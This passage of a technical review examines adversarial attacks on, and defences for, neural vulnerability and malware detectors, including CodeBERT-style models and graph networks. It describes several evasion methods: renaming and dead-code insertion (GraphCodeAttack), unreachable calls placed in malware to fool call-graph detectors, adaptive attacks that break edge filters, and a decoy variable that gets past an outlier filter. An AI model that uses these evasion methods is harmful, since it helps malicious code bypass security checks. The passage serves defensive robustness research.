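The clone-detection average given here for RoPGen is the mean of its three results, because the 3.52 printed in the paper does not match them. ENBECOME has little effect on defect-detection accuracy, though its reported results are inconsistent. The abstract gives a 0.29% drop, but the detailed results show a rise from 61.86% to 62.15%. On a separate sample of 1,000 functions, accuracy fell from 64.3% to 62.9%.

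The gains barely depend on how heavily ENBECOME scrambles the names. ALERT's success rate was 47.0% with no scrambling, 10.2% at a perturbation rate of 0.3 and 9.1% at a rate of 1.0. This suggests the attacks find names that work only with their exact spelling. An attacker who searched for names that still work after scrambling might do much better, but Han and colleagues don't describe such an attack.

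The average certified radius was 1.63 names in defect detection, where a function has 6.55 names on average, and 2.39 in clone detection, where a sample has 8.20. Even if the proof held, these radii would not explain the fall in attack success, since attacks such as ALERT can rename more than one or two variables. An attacker who writes a whole function also chooses all its names.

Han and colleagues repeated the ALERT test in defect detection on five models:

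| Model | Accuracy, before and after | Attack success, before and after | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 61.86 / 62.15 | 46.80 / 8.74 | 1.85 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 64.31 / 63.10 | 79.11 / 25.46 | 1.43 |
| CodeT5 | 64.20 / 63.61 | 77.88 / 13.32 | 1.61 |
| StarCoder | 50.14 / 49.01 | 86.54 / 30.04 | 1.74 |
| CodeLlama | 48.16 / 45.75 | 68.74 / 28.65 | 1.02 |

StarCoder and CodeLlama are right about half the time on a question with two possible answers, so a guarantee that their answers will not change is of little use. The paper gives CodeBERT's radius as 1.85 here and 1.63 in the main experiment, and does not explain the difference.

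ENBECOME runs the model 100 times per query. In defect detection, Han and colleagues measured 0.724 seconds per function, against 0.010 for RoPGen and 0.015 for SPACE. They count the time to make the copies, 1,328 seconds for 1,000 functions, as preparation, but every new function needs new copies, so the total is about 2 seconds per function. SPACE needs 2,240 seconds of extra training, but only once, so ENBECOME takes more time overall after about 1,100 functions.

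Using 1,000 copies instead of 100 did not lower attack success, so Han and colleagues settled on 100. But more copies would strengthen the certificate. If 9,000 of 10,000 copies voted "vulnerable" in the worked example, the lower bound would rise from 0.775 to about 0.89 and the radius from 2 to 3, even with Levine and Feizi's stricter bound. For images, *RRISE* (2026) gives the usual number as up to 100,000 copies per ImageNet photograph.

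### Structural edits and graph networks

The guarantee covers only renaming. Han and colleagues define an adversarial example as a program with altered identifiers, so the guarantee does not cover a converted loop or a split condition, and every renamed copy would still contain the edit. CODA's success rate fell from 44.39% to 11.70%, which is good evidence that voting can disrupt such attacks, but no theorem limits how well a better attack could do. This gap matters for program graphs because *Learning-based Models for Vulnerability Detection* (2024) found that edits such as inserting an empty `if(0) {}` made graph-based detectors lose much more performance than detectors that read code as a sequence.

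None of the five models is a GNN, although GraphCodeBERT, a transformer, uses data flow. The vote would also work with a GNN, since smoothing makes no assumptions about the model's architecture, as Cohen and colleagues stress in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019).

Some certificates for GNNs do cover structure, with radii that count changes to the graph. *AGNNCert* (Li and Wang, 2025) covers added and deleted edges, added and deleted nodes, and changed node features, all at once. A hash function assigns each edge to one of many subgraphs, the GNN classifies every subgraph, and the majority label becomes the prediction. A changed edge affects only one subgraph and so at most one vote. If the GNN labels 40 of 50 subgraphs "vulnerable" and 10 "safe", each changed vote narrows the gap of 30 by at most 2, so 14 changed edges can't overturn the result. The method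 uses no sampling, so the guarantee holds with certainty.

On standard graph-classification benchmarks, about 60% of graphs were classified correctly with a proof that 10 changes could not alter the answer. Ten changes is a small budget for source code, as three edits to `read_at` show. The change counts for these edits assume a simplified graph with syntax, NextToken and data-flow edges in one direction only.

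| Edit | Counted by ENBECOME as | Node labels changed | New nodes | Edges added or removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rename `i` to `flag` | 1 name | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Change `i > len` to `len < i` | Not covered | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| Copy `i` into `j` and read `buf[j]` | Not covered | 1 | 6 | At least 17 |

Reordering the comparison removes four NextToken edges and adds four. A moved edge counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion, as it does in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) for attacks on training graphs. Copying `i` adds a declaration node, five tokens and the edges that connect them. This one harmless line far exceeds the budget of 10. Li and Wang's second version assigns edges by the node they leave, so an added node counts once however many edges it has. By that count the line counts as about 9 changes, and a second such line would exceed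 the budget. Splitting a condition copies a whole block of code and would usually exceed the budget on its own.

Applying the method to program graphs raises two further problems. The hash in the method that Li and Wang build on depends on node numbers, which a parser reassigns each time it reads the source. Adding a line near the top of a function would shift the numbers of everything below it and send many unchanged edges to different subgraphs, which the certificate does not count. A defender would need node numbers that stay the same when the source changes. Splitting the graph also separates related evidence. With 50 subgraphs, the edge from the comparison to its `i` and the LastRead edge from there to `buf[i]` have only a 1 in 50 chance of landing in the same subgraph, so few of the voters could connect the faulty test with the unsafe read.

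Adding random noise to the edges, the closer analogue of image smoothing, works badly on sparse graphs. *Certifiably Robust Graph Contrastive Learning* (2023) warns that it creates too many spurious edges, and its own method only deletes edges. The graphs of Allamanis and colleagues average 2,228 nodes, which gives about 5 million possible edges of each type. Adding each with a probability of 0.1% would introduce about 5,000 false edges to about 8,350 real ones. Edits to source code also tend to add edges, and *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data* (2020) found that added edges are the hardest change to certify. *Collective Certified Robustness against Graph Injection Attacks* (2024) handles added nodes directly but caps the number of edges each may have. The survey *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) also concludes that certified methods cover only restricted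 attacks and modest budgets.

### Was ENBECOME the first?

Han and colleagues call ENBECOME, to the best of their knowledge, the "first work to establish certified robustness for neural code models", but related work came earlier. Wang and colleagues proved their normalisation guarantee for models of source code in 2020, although FastNorm only approximates it. *RS-Del* (2023) certifies malware detectors that read a program's bytes against insertions, deletions and substitutions. Li and Wang tested AGNNCert on Big-Vul's 10,900 vulnerable C++ samples a year before ENBECOME appeared. ENBECOME may still be the first attempt to certify pretrained models of source code against renamed variables by voting, but its certificate would hold only if it used masks instead of character edits.

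## The case for defences built for general graphs

AGNNCert comes from research on general graph networks, such as models that sort papers in a citation network by topic. Graph-based code models pass messages in much the same way, so a defender might do better to borrow from graph learning than from vision. Graph researchers have long studied attackers who add and remove edges, a kind of change that has no equivalent in images.

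Most of these studies use citation networks such as Cora ML and Citeseer. Each node is a paper, each edge is a citation, and a node's features record which words from a fixed list appear in the paper. The model, usually a GCN, is trained on the topics of some papers and predicts the rest. Nettack, a standard attack, changes a few edges around one paper to make the model get its topic wrong. In these studies the attacker often changes the graph before the model trains, which is called poisoning. An attacker who submits a vulnerable function to a trained detector acts after training, which is called evasion.

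### Removing edges that look wrong

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data*, compared the papers at the two ends of each edge using the Jaccard similarity:

$$J_{u,v} = \frac{M_{11}}{M_{01}+M_{10}+M_{11}}$$

Here $M_{11}$ is the number of words that appear in both papers, and $M_{01}$ and $M_{10}$ are the numbers that appear in only one or the other. They found that attacks add edges more often than they remove them, and tend to connect the target to papers unlike it. In one case, Nettack removed a paper's link to a similar paper and added links to two others that shared no words with it.

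Before training, GCN-Jaccard deletes every edge between nodes with a similarity of zero. Nettack reduced a GCN's accuracy on 40 selected Cora ML papers to 2.5%, and GCN-Jaccard raised it to 60%. Accuracy on the unattacked graph fell only slightly, from 80.9% to 80.7%.

GCN-SVD, from Entezari, Al-Sayouri and colleagues, in *All You Need Is Low (Rank)*, follows the reasoning behind JPEG compression as an image defence, which is that attacks hide in fine detail. It applies singular value decomposition (SVD) to the adjacency matrix $A$, which has a 1 wherever two nodes share an edge. The decomposition writes $A$ as a sum of simple patterns, and the defence keeps only the $r$ patterns with the largest weights $\sigma_i$:

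$$A_r = \sum_{i=1}^{r} \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}$$

The defence keeps only the patterns with the largest weights in the graph's matrix, which describe broad structure such as groups of papers that cite each other. Nettack makes $d+2$ changes around a paper with $d$ neighbours, and the largest weight in the matrix of those changes is $\sqrt{d+2}$. For a paper with seven neighbours this is 3, so the defence should discard the attack if the smallest weight it keeps is above 3. On Citeseer, the defence reduced Nettack's success rate from 98% to 36%.

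*GNNGuard* (Zhang and Zitnik, 2020) moved the filter inside the network. At every layer, GNNGuard calculates the cosine similarity between the states of two connected nodes, gives messages from similar neighbours more weight, and drops edges that score below a threshold. In one example, an attacker added four fake citations between a paper on peer-to-peer networks and papers on artificial intelligence. A GNN trained on the altered graph gave the paper the wrong topic, but with GNNGuard it gave the right one. In a larger test on Cora, a direct attack reduced a GCN's accuracy from 82.6% to 25.0%. Under the same attack, accuracy was 47.5% with GCN-SVD, 52.5% with GCN-Jaccard and 70.5% with GNNGuard.

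### What adaptive attacks did to these defences

These gains largely disappeared once the attacker took the defence into account. In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023) sorted 49 published defences into categories. Before running any experiments, they chose seven, including GCN-Jaccard, GCN-SVD and GNNGuard, and they designed an attack for each.

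An attacker can get past GCN-Jaccard by considering only edges that pass its filter, and the first working attack on it took about half an hour to develop. The attack on GCN-SVD took three days, because the decomposition gives unstable gradients. Mujkanovic and colleagues replaced the decomposition with weights that estimate how much of each new edge would remain after the defence, much as BPDA replaces an image preprocessor. The resulting attacks often linked papers to others that already had many neighbours. With 2% of the edges in Cora ML changed, the accuracy of GCN-SVD fell below 24%.

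Across the seven defences, measured robustness was on average 40% lower under adaptive attacks than under attacks designed for an undefended GCN. Almost half of the defences did worse than the undefended GCN, even after tuning to improve their robustness. GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC kept some of their advantage in some settings. GRAND trains on copies of the data with randomly blanked features. Soft-Median-GDC replaces the usual average of neighbours' messages with something closer to a median, which gives less weight to outliers.

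Entezari and colleagues had already built an attack on their own defence. It succeeded, but they considered it detectable because it changed how many neighbours nodes typically have. Like Mujkanovic and colleagues, *GPromptShield* (2026) explains the failures by noting that a defence that looks for one property of adversarial edges, such as low similarity, fails when the attacker chooses edges without that property. The paper also describes a newer approach that trains a detector on edges generated by an attack and removes any edge that looks foreign to the original graph.

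### Adversarial training on edge flips

*Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) adapts PGD to edges and uses it for adversarial training. The attack gives each pair of nodes a number $s$ between 0 and 1, where 1 means adding the edge if it is missing or removing it if it exists. A citation graph of 2,708 papers has about 3.7 million such numbers. Their continuous values give the attacker a gradient to follow, as DAMP's one-hot vector does.

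After each step, the attack projects the numbers back into the budget $\epsilon$, the number of flips allowed. If they add up to more than $\epsilon$, it subtracts the same amount $\mu$ from each and sets any negative results to zero. Suppose the numbers for three candidate flips are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and the budget is one flip. Subtracting 0.2 gives 0.7, 0.3 and 0, which add up to 1. The attack then treats these numbers as probabilities, draws several sets of flips, and keeps the most damaging set within the budget.

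Xu and colleagues reported better robustness with no loss of accuracy, but Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023) later found a flaw in this kind of test. In *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, they point out that the test papers and their citations were already in the graph during training. A model could memorise that clean graph and use it in place of the attacker's version, which would make it perfectly robust without learning anything useful about attacks.

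The training method also leaked information about the test papers. A first model predicted topics for the unlabelled papers, including the test papers, and a second model trained on those predictions. Gosch and colleagues found that most of the robustness came from this step, and that adversarial training without it could make the model less robust. Tests on program graphs usually avoid this flaw, because each new function is a separate graph that the model has not seen.

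Gosch and colleagues repeated the experiment with the test papers removed from the training graph. They also used a more flexible network, GPRGNN. A GCN combines information from neighbours in a fixed way, whereas GPRGNN learns how much weight to give information from each distance:

$$\mathrm{softmax}\Big(\sum_{k=0}^{K}\gamma_k\,\tilde{A}^k H\Big)$$

Here $H$ contains a representation of each node's own features, $\tilde{A}$ is a rescaled adjacency matrix, and $\gamma_k$ is the learned weight for information from $k$ steps away. The attack in the table could change 25% as many edges as the attacked nodes have, but no more than half the original number at any one node. Each cell shows accuracy without an attack, then under attack, in percent:

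| Graph | GCN, ordinary training | GPRGNN, ordinary training | GPRGNN, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 72.0 / 45.3 | 74.2 / 50.8 | 73.7 / 70.1 |
| Cora ML | 82.5 / 48.5 | 83.5 / 57.0 | 83.3 / 74.4 |
| WikiCS | 74.6 / 35.4 | 72.8 / 49.7 | 73.3 / 62.8 |
| Squirrel | 42.0 / 15.8 | 40.0 / 28.4 | 37.8 / 33.8 |

These attacks were adaptive, so this is much better evidence than the original results for the edge filters. Accuracy on unattacked graphs fell only slightly, if at all, except on Squirrel. The gain from adversarial training also depended on the architecture. On Citeseer, accuracy under attack rose by 10.9 points for a GCN and by 19.3 for GPRGNN.

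The limit on changes at each node also matters. Changing 5% of the edges in Cora ML means 798 changes, and the average paper has fewer than six links, so an attacker with no per-node limit could replace all the neighbours of many papers. When Gosch and colleagues trained GPRGNN against such an attacker on a small social network, the model learned to ignore almost all the edges. This would make it very robust to changes in the graph, but it would no longer benefit from using the graph.

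### Program edges join unlike nodes

None of these experiments used program graphs, so the argument for transfer depends on how similar program graphs are to the graphs that were tested. Citation networks have homophily, meaning that connected nodes tend to be alike. In a program graph, a syntax edge joins a `>` to a variable, and a data-flow edge may join two variables with different names.

The version of `read_at` that copies `i` into `j` shows what a similarity filter would do. If each node's only feature is its label, GCN-Jaccard treats the four edges between the faulty comparison and the array index as follows:

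| Step | Edge | Type | Similarity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `>` to the `i` in the test | Syntax | 0 | Deleted |
| 2 | That `i` to the `i` in the declaration | LastRead | 1 | Kept |
| 3 | The copied `i` to `j` | ComputedFrom | 0 | Deleted |
| 4 | `j` in the declaration to the `j` in `buf[j]` | LastWrite | 1 | Kept |

The filter deletes every edge between nodes with different labels, including the data-flow edge that shows `j` is a copy of `i`. This leaves a separate group of nodes for each name, so the comparison can no longer affect the state of the array index, however many steps the network runs.

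A defender could exempt syntax edges from the filter. The message could then still arrive in five steps through the declaration's syntax node. Adding each variable's type to its features would also keep the ComputedFrom edge, because both variables are `unsigned` and their similarity would be 1/3. But a line such as `int j = i;` would still score 0, and conversions between signed and unsigned numbers are a common source of memory bugs. The edge filter of Bielik and Vechev avoids this problem because it selects edges by how useful they are for the prediction.

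GNNGuard has a version for graphs whose edges join unlike nodes. It compares nodes by the structure around them, such as the triangles and stars they belong to, instead of by their features. Zhang and Zitnik tested it on artificial graphs of 1,000 nodes, each made of a cycle with small house shapes attached, where a node's label was its position in the shape. Its accuracy under attack was up to 77.5%, compared with at most 45.0% without a defence. A program graph would need a separate measure of similarity for each edge type, since two uses of a variable should have the same name but an operator and its operand should not.

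Low-rank approximation fits even less well. NextToken edges form a chain through the whole function. The largest singular value of a chain of any length is below 2, while four changed edges at one node give a value of exactly 2, so no cut-off can keep the chain and remove the attack. The chain's weight is also spread over many patterns, so keeping the largest tenth preserves only about 20% of its total squared weight. Nodes with many children, such as long blocks of statements, add some larger values to a full program graph, but these carry little information about data flow.

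The more basic problem is that an attacker who edits source code can't add an edge that looks foreign. If the attacker adds `unsigned j = i;`, the parser and analyser produce the same kinds of edges as they do for ordinary code. The detector described in *GPromptShield* learns to recognise foreign edges, so it would probably find little to remove.

Adversarial training does not depend on adversarial edges looking unusual, so it could also work on graphs like Squirrel, where most edges join nodes of different classes. For code, however, training on edge flips would produce graphs that no program has, as well as graphs with the wrong label. For example, the repaired version of `read_at` tests `i >= len`. Flipping the control-flow edges around this test could give the graph of a function that reads the buffer without first checking the index. The graph would still be labelled "safe", so the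 model would learn to accept an unguarded read. Limiting flips to half the edges at each node doesn't prevent this, since one or two flips can be enough.

Adversarial training is more likely to carry over to program graphs if the attacker chooses among valid program rewrites instead of edge flips. GPRGNN's flexible architecture may also help. A GGNN already has a separate matrix for each edge type, so it could learn to rely less on token order and more on data flow, but it always sums the messages from all its neighbours. GPRGNN treats all edges alike, so it would need a separate set of weights for each edge type on program graphs.

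### Call graphs in malware detection

Function-call graphs are a better match for these defences. Each node is a function and each edge means that one function calls another, so an attacker can add an edge by adding a call. Rath and colleagues describe an attack on malware detectors that works by inserting calls into the malware inside a "try-catch trap". For example, a call placed after a statement that always raises an exception never runs, but a tool that builds the graph without running the program will usually include it. The malware behaves as before, but the detector classifies it as harmless.

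This resembles the attacks on citation networks in two ways. The attacker mainly adds edges, since deleting a call the malware needs would break it. Adding a call also changes little else in the graph, because a graph of only functions and calls does not include the surrounding instructions. Adversarial training on added edges would therefore mostly use graphs that a real attacker could produce, provided it adds only calls the language allows. Training on removed edges would be less realistic, although an attacker can remove an edge by routing the call through a new function.

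The similarity filters remain a poor fit for call graphs. A function that handles a button press has little in common with the system function that sends a text message, but a call from one to the other may be the evidence of malware. A filter that removes edges between unlike functions could delete that call. The attacker can also insert calls between similar functions, or copy a whole group of functions from a harmless app, as Pierazzi and colleagues did to evade a linear malware detector. A developer wrote the calls within the copied group for a working app, so GNNGuard would probably treat them as normal too.

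The budgets used for citation networks are also too small for program graphs. Gosch and colleagues let the attacker change at most half the edges at a node, but a malware author can insert a hundred unused calls into one function with almost no effort. Defences that limit the influence of outlying neighbours, such as Soft-Median-GDC, depend on most neighbours being legitimate. An attacker who adds seven calls to a function with six real ones controls most of its outgoing edges.

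## Do the measured gains hold against new transformations and informed attackers?

In most of the tests described so far, the attacker used edits that the defender had prepared for. Rath and colleagues, for example, tested the retrained ReGVD against the same rewriting rules that had produced its training data. A real attacker may use an edit that the defender left out, or study the defence and design an attack around it.

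### Training on one edit and testing on another

Risse and Böhme (2023), in *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*, ran the most systematic test of unfamiliar edits. They fine-tuned six vulnerability detectors (CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT, UniXcoder, CoTexT, VulBERTa and PLBart), all transformers that read code as tokens rather than passing messages over a program graph. The data came from Devign and from VulDeePecker, a set of 61,600 C and C++ samples that mainly covers buffer and resource-management errors.

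They wrote ten transformations and added an eleventh that picks one of the ten at random for each function. One renames the parameters, one renames the function, and one reorders the parameters. Four change only comments or white space, including one that pastes code from the training set into a comment. The other three insert code that never runs, move the body into a separate function, or add a new function and call it.

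They then measured each detector with an altered test set and three kinds of training set. The table shows the average change from the score on unaltered data, which was 65.7% accuracy on Devign and an F1 of about 87 on VulDeePecker:

| Training data | Devign, accuracy | VulDeePecker, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | −2.5 points | −4.3 points |
| Altered in the same way as the test data | −0.7 points | −0.8 points |
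| Altered in a different way | −3.2 points | −5.9 points |

Training on the matching edit recovered 69.0% of the loss on Devign and 66.2% on VulDeePecker, but training on a different edit made the loss 30.2% larger on Devign and 77.5% larger on VulDeePecker. Risse and Böhme conclude that the models overfit to whatever the training edit introduced.

The percentages make the harm from mismatched training look larger than it was. On Devign, a 30.2% larger loss in accuracy amounts to 0.7 points, and each score in the comparison across models is a detector's best test-set result from ten passes over the training data. On VulDeePecker, CoTexT's loss more than tripled, but only from 0.6 points with ordinary training to 2.0 with mismatched training, while GraphCodeBERT and VulBERTa did slightly better with mismatched training. It is safer to conclude that training on one edit gave almost no protection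 against another.

The result also doesn't apply directly to adversarial training. Risse and Böhme altered every function in the training set, so the retrained detectors never saw an original, whereas the adversarial training that Yefet and colleagues used still includes the loss on the original program. Risse and Böhme also applied each edit once, without searching for a version that fooled the model.

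The averages hide large differences between edits. On Devign, adding white space lowered every detector's score by less than one point, and renaming lowered it by about one point or less. Adding and calling a new function lowered scores by 1.8 to 18.1 points, depending on the detector, and reordering the parameters lowered them by 2.3 to 10.6. This report classes reordering parameters as a label-preserving edit because it breaks every caller that still uses the old order.

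Risse and Böhme also tested whether detectors could tell vulnerable functions from their repaired versions, using 26,200 functions in all. Detectors trained on Devign averaged 43.4% accuracy, below the 50% expected from guessing. Training on such pairs raised this only to 59.8%. A defence can make a detector stable by teaching it to ignore small changes. Repairs are often small changes too, such as `>` to `>=` in `read_at`, so robustness to edits is of little use unless the detector can still recognise a repair.

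### Dead code mined from the model's own answers

Fixed lists of edits also limit attackers. Nguyen, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Code Models with Discriminative Graph Patterns*, built GraphCodeAttack, which finds new edits automatically. It runs the target model on a set of programs, records the answers, and looks for syntax-tree patterns that are common in programs with one answer and rare in programs with the other. For a set of patterns $\mathcal{P}$, it maximises

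$$q(\mathcal{P}) = -\sum_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\big(|\mathcal{T}_{0,\bar P}|\,|\mathcal{T}_{1,\bar P}| + |\mathcal{T}_{0,P}|\,|\mathcal{T}_{1,P}|\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{T}_{0,P}$ is the set of programs that the model put in class 0 and that contain pattern $P$, and $\mathcal{T}_{0,\bar P}$ is the set of class 0 programs without it. Suppose the model classified 100 programs as safe and 100 as vulnerable. A pattern found in 80 of the safe programs and 10 of the vulnerable ones contributes −(20 × 90 + 80 × 10) = −2,600. A pattern found in half of each group contributes −5,000, so the search ranks the first pattern higher.

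A pattern has structure but no names or operators, so a separate language model fills in the blanks. The attack inserts the result next to the statement that matters most to the prediction and makes sure that it never runs. In `read_at`, it might produce this:

```c
char read_at(char *buf, unsigned len, unsigned i) {
    if (false && (i < len))
        len = i;
    if (i > len)
        return 0;
    return buf[i];
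}
```

The new branch never runs, but an analyser that doesn't evaluate the condition will add a LastWrite edge from `len = i` to the `len` in the real test. Nguyen and colleagues note that GraphCodeBERT's data flow does not filter out dead branches, so the same kind of edit can alter that model's input.

On vulnerability detection, GraphCodeAttack fooled CodeBERT on 77.4% of functions and GraphCodeBERT on 79.9%. ALERT, which only renames variables, reached 53.6% and 76.9%. On clone detection with GraphCodeBERT, GraphCodeAttack was the weakest of the three attacks compared, at 5.3%.

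Nguyen and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on examples from one attack and tested them on examples from another. CARROT is an attack that renames identifiers at random in the version they used. The table shows how often each fine-tuned model was right on GraphCodeAttack's examples:

| Task and model | Fine-tuned on CARROT | Fine-tuned on ALERT | Fine-tuned on GraphCodeAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
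| Authorship, CodeBERT | 29.2% | 60.7% | 76.6% |
| Authorship, GraphCodeBERT | 1.0% | 2.7% | 41.4% |
| Vulnerability, CodeBERT | 59.6% | 57.9% | 60.5% |
| Vulnerability, GraphCodeBERT | 57.8% | 58.2% | 60.0% |

On authorship attribution, the result agrees with Risse and Böhme's. Training on renamed programs left GraphCodeBERT almost defenceless against inserted code, although the test set has only 132 files. On vulnerability detection, the type of training hardly mattered. Robustness to renaming could have carried over to inserted code, or fine-tuning of any kind could change the model enough that old adversarial examples stop working. Results for a model fine-tuned again on unaltered code would show which explanation is right, but the comparison doesn't include one.

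A model trained on renamed variables has not seen the kind of change GraphCodeAttack makes, but a normaliser that evaluates constant conditions would delete the whole `false && ...` branch, unless the attacker used a condition that is harder to evaluate.

### Edits outside any list

Researchers have begun to generate the edits automatically. In *Auto-SPT*, Hooda, Christodorescu and colleagues (2025) count only eight distinct transformations in the earlier work they review. They had a language model invent 20 more and write a program to carry out each. The new edits include flattening nested arrays, replacing conditional expressions with arithmetic on true-or-false values, and turning a loop into a chain of generators. They checked each edit on 1,000 Python programs with unit tests, and at least nine worked on every program.

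A search guided by the target model's score then combined the edits. A fine-tuned CodeBERT rated the distance between two programs from 0 (the same behaviour) to 1 (different). The average distance between a program and its rewritten version was 0.947, against 0.243 for edits from earlier work. A detector that resisted the eight familiar edits could therefore still fail badly on others. The rewritten programs probably look strange, so these edits suit an attacker who doesn't have to get past a human reviewer.

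*Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis* takes its edits from commits in real repositories. These edits are harder for an agent to recognise and undo than fixed ones such as loop unrolling. The paper argues that training on more varied data is not an effective defence, because leading code models still fail on them after training on huge amounts of code. That evidence is indirect, since ordinary pretraining does not teach a model to give the same answer to two versions of a program.

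FastNorm and SPACE were tested against some edits beyond those they targeted, and both held up fairly well, but neither was tested against an attacker who concentrated on what the defence missed.

### Does more varied training help?

Risse and Böhme's mismatched test is arguably too harsh, because a sensible defender would train on many edits. In another experiment, they left out one transformation, altered each training function with a random choice from the other nine, and tested on the one left out. This recovered part of the lost accuracy for all six detectors, more than training on a single different edit but less than training on the matching one. They had expected some recovery because several of their edits are near-duplicates, such as adding one kind of comment or another.

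Malware research has stronger evidence for the reply. *REPLICANT* (2026) trains an attacker that learns a general policy for altering malware, then hardens classifiers on the examples it produces. The hardened classifiers also resisted an attacker they had not trained against, which *REPLICANT* attributes to the diversity of the examples. Hardening lowered F1 in the first month of testing, by an average of 5.6 points with one training attacker and 3.1 with the other. Over the whole test period, as malware changed, the classifiers hardened with the learned policy gained 2.8 points on average.

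However, an unseen attacker may use familiar edits, since two attackers can search the same list of edits in different ways. *REPLICANT* attributes the gain to better coverage of the space of perturbations, which suggests that both attackers drew on much the same space. That is encouraging for a defender who knows the attacker's tools, but it is weaker evidence about new ones. *Phantomware* (2026) criticises another malware defence, EXE-scanner, for testing only on the attacks that had produced its training set. It adds that a small malware collection limits how diverse adversarial training can be.

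Hooda and colleagues report that training on their generated edits makes clone detectors robust to transformed code. They also define diversity in a way that a defender could use to choose training edits. The diameter $\mathcal{D}_k^T(x)$ is the largest distance, according to the model, between two versions of program $x$ that $k$ edits from the set $T$ can produce. Diversity compares it with the average diameter after removing one edit:

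$$\Delta_k^T(x) = \frac{\mathcal{D}_k^T(x)}{\mathbb{E}_{t\in T}\,\mathcal{D}_k^{T\setminus t}(x)}$$

Suppose a set of three edits has a diameter of 0.9, and removing each edit in turn leaves diameters of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4. The average of these is 0.7, so the diversity is 0.9 / 0.7, or about 1.29. If all three edits inserted comments, removing any one would change little, and the ratio would be close to 1. A list of ten such edits would look varied but cover only one kind of change.

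An experiment to test this would group code edits into six families, such as renaming, dead code, comparisons, loops, conditions and moving code between functions. The defender would train a graph-based detector on the original functions plus the worst-case rewrites from one family, then two, and so on up to five. An attacker would then run a new search using only the sixth family. The control would be a detector retrained without rewrites, and all detectors would have to flag the same share of safe functions.

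If attack success on the sixth family fell steadily as the defender added other families to training, varied training would generalise. If it stayed close to the control, adversarial training would be protecting against one family at a time. The compute looks manageable, since all of Risse and Böhme's experiments took about 60 days on one high-end GPU, for six models much larger than most GNNs, though adversarial search would add to that time.

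### What the attackers knew

The table lists what the attacker had in the main tests on code models and how the attack worked.

| Defence | What the attacker had | Attack | Search per program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training of code2vec | The retrained model and its gradients | New search on the retrained model | At most 6 names |
| Outlier filter on code2vec | The model, but not the filter | Search that ignored the filter | At most 6 names |
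| SPACE | Published renaming attacks | MHM, Greedy-Attack and ALERT | Set by each attack |
| Refined graphs (Bielik and Vechev) | The positions that can still affect the prediction | New random search | 1,300 rounds |
| ReGVD retrained on rewrites | The verdict only | Every version that the training rules produce | About 69 versions |
| Fine-tuning on GraphCodeAttack's patterns | The original model's outputs | Examples fixed before fine-tuning | Up to 2,000 queries or 100 seconds |
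| CausalVul | Nothing about the defended model | Test sets fixed in advance | None |
| FastNorm | 42 edits, 7 of them without a rule | Tree search | Minutes |
| ENBECOME | Published attacks, none built for voting | MHM, ALERT and CODA | Set by each attack |

None of these tests used an attack designed to get around the particular defence. Bielik and Vechev came closest, because their search skipped edits that could not affect the prediction. Attacks tailored to the defence undid most of the gains of GNN defences on citation networks, so they could also greatly reduce the gains measured for filters and voting on code. Exact normalisation and masking every name are safer, because their guarantees don't depend on what the attacker knows.

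Some of the searches were also small. Yefet and colleagues tried at most six new names per program on code2vec, out of a very large vocabulary. A much simpler attack counts how often each name appears in the training data under the attacker's target label, and needs no access to the model. In renaming attacks on the undefended model, it beat DAMP for four of ten target labels. For `run`, it reduced code2vec's robustness to 40.9%, compared with 51.5% under DAMP. Yefet and colleagues tested the defended models only with DAMP, so those models may be less robust than the results suggest.

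Fixed adversarial examples are an even weaker test. Yefet and colleagues found that such examples generally did not transfer from one program to another, and saw no significant evidence of transfer between GNN-FiLM and the GGNN. If old examples often fail on a different model, a retrained model can perform well on them without having become robust.

### Getting past the outlier filter

An attacker who knows about Yefet and colleagues' outlier filter can add it to the search as a constraint:

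$$\max_{j}\; L(\theta, x_{i\to j}, y) \quad\text{subject to}\quad d(j) \le \sigma$$

Here $x_{i\to j}$ is the program after renaming `i` to $j$, $d(j)$ is the distance the filter calculates, and $\sigma$ is its threshold. In the earlier example, `flag` raised the estimated loss by 2.1, but its distance of 1.08 was above the threshold of 1. Suppose the vocabulary also contains `end`, with the vector (0.7, −0.3). Renaming `i` to `end` raises the estimated loss by 1.4, and the distance of `end` is only 0.73, so the filter allows it. The filter reduces the attacker's estimated gain by a third but doesn't stop the attack.

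The attacker could even keep `flag`. The filter masks only one variable, so the attacker can add an unused one with a more unusual name. If the new name's vector were (1.5, −1.5), its distance would be 1.89, and the distance of `flag` would fall to 0.55 because the average would move closer to `flag`. The filter would then mask the decoy and pass `flag` to the model. This attack takes two edits, one more than Yefet and colleagues allow, and fails if the defender removes unused variables first. It would need testing on real code2vec vectors, but it shows why someone who has read the filter's code should test the filter.

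### What a fair test on program graphs requires

An adaptive test on code needs a good search, as a test on images does, and also proof that each altered program is valid. Nguyen and colleagues run a parser on every candidate and discard those that still contain an error after five attempts. A parser accepts `if (false && (count > 0))` even when no variable `count` exists, so a program that passes may not compile. Compiling would catch that mistake but not a change in what the program does.

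Hooda and colleagues run unit tests, which catch many changes in behaviour but can miss changes that matter for security. If the tests for `read_at` use only valid positions, the buggy and repaired versions both pass. The tester should also call the function with `i` equal to `len` and confirm that the buggy version still reads past the end of the buffer.

The original label needs checking too. Risse and Böhme inspected 100 Devign functions labelled vulnerable and found that 68 were vulnerable and 23 were not. They could not decide on the other nine within ten minutes each. If a detector changes its answer on one of the 23 from "vulnerable" to "safe", an evasion rate counts the correction as a successful attack. Risse and Böhme expect comparisons between altered and unaltered data to hold despite such errors, which is plausible for averages but less so for tests on 40 functions, like the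 one on ReGVD.

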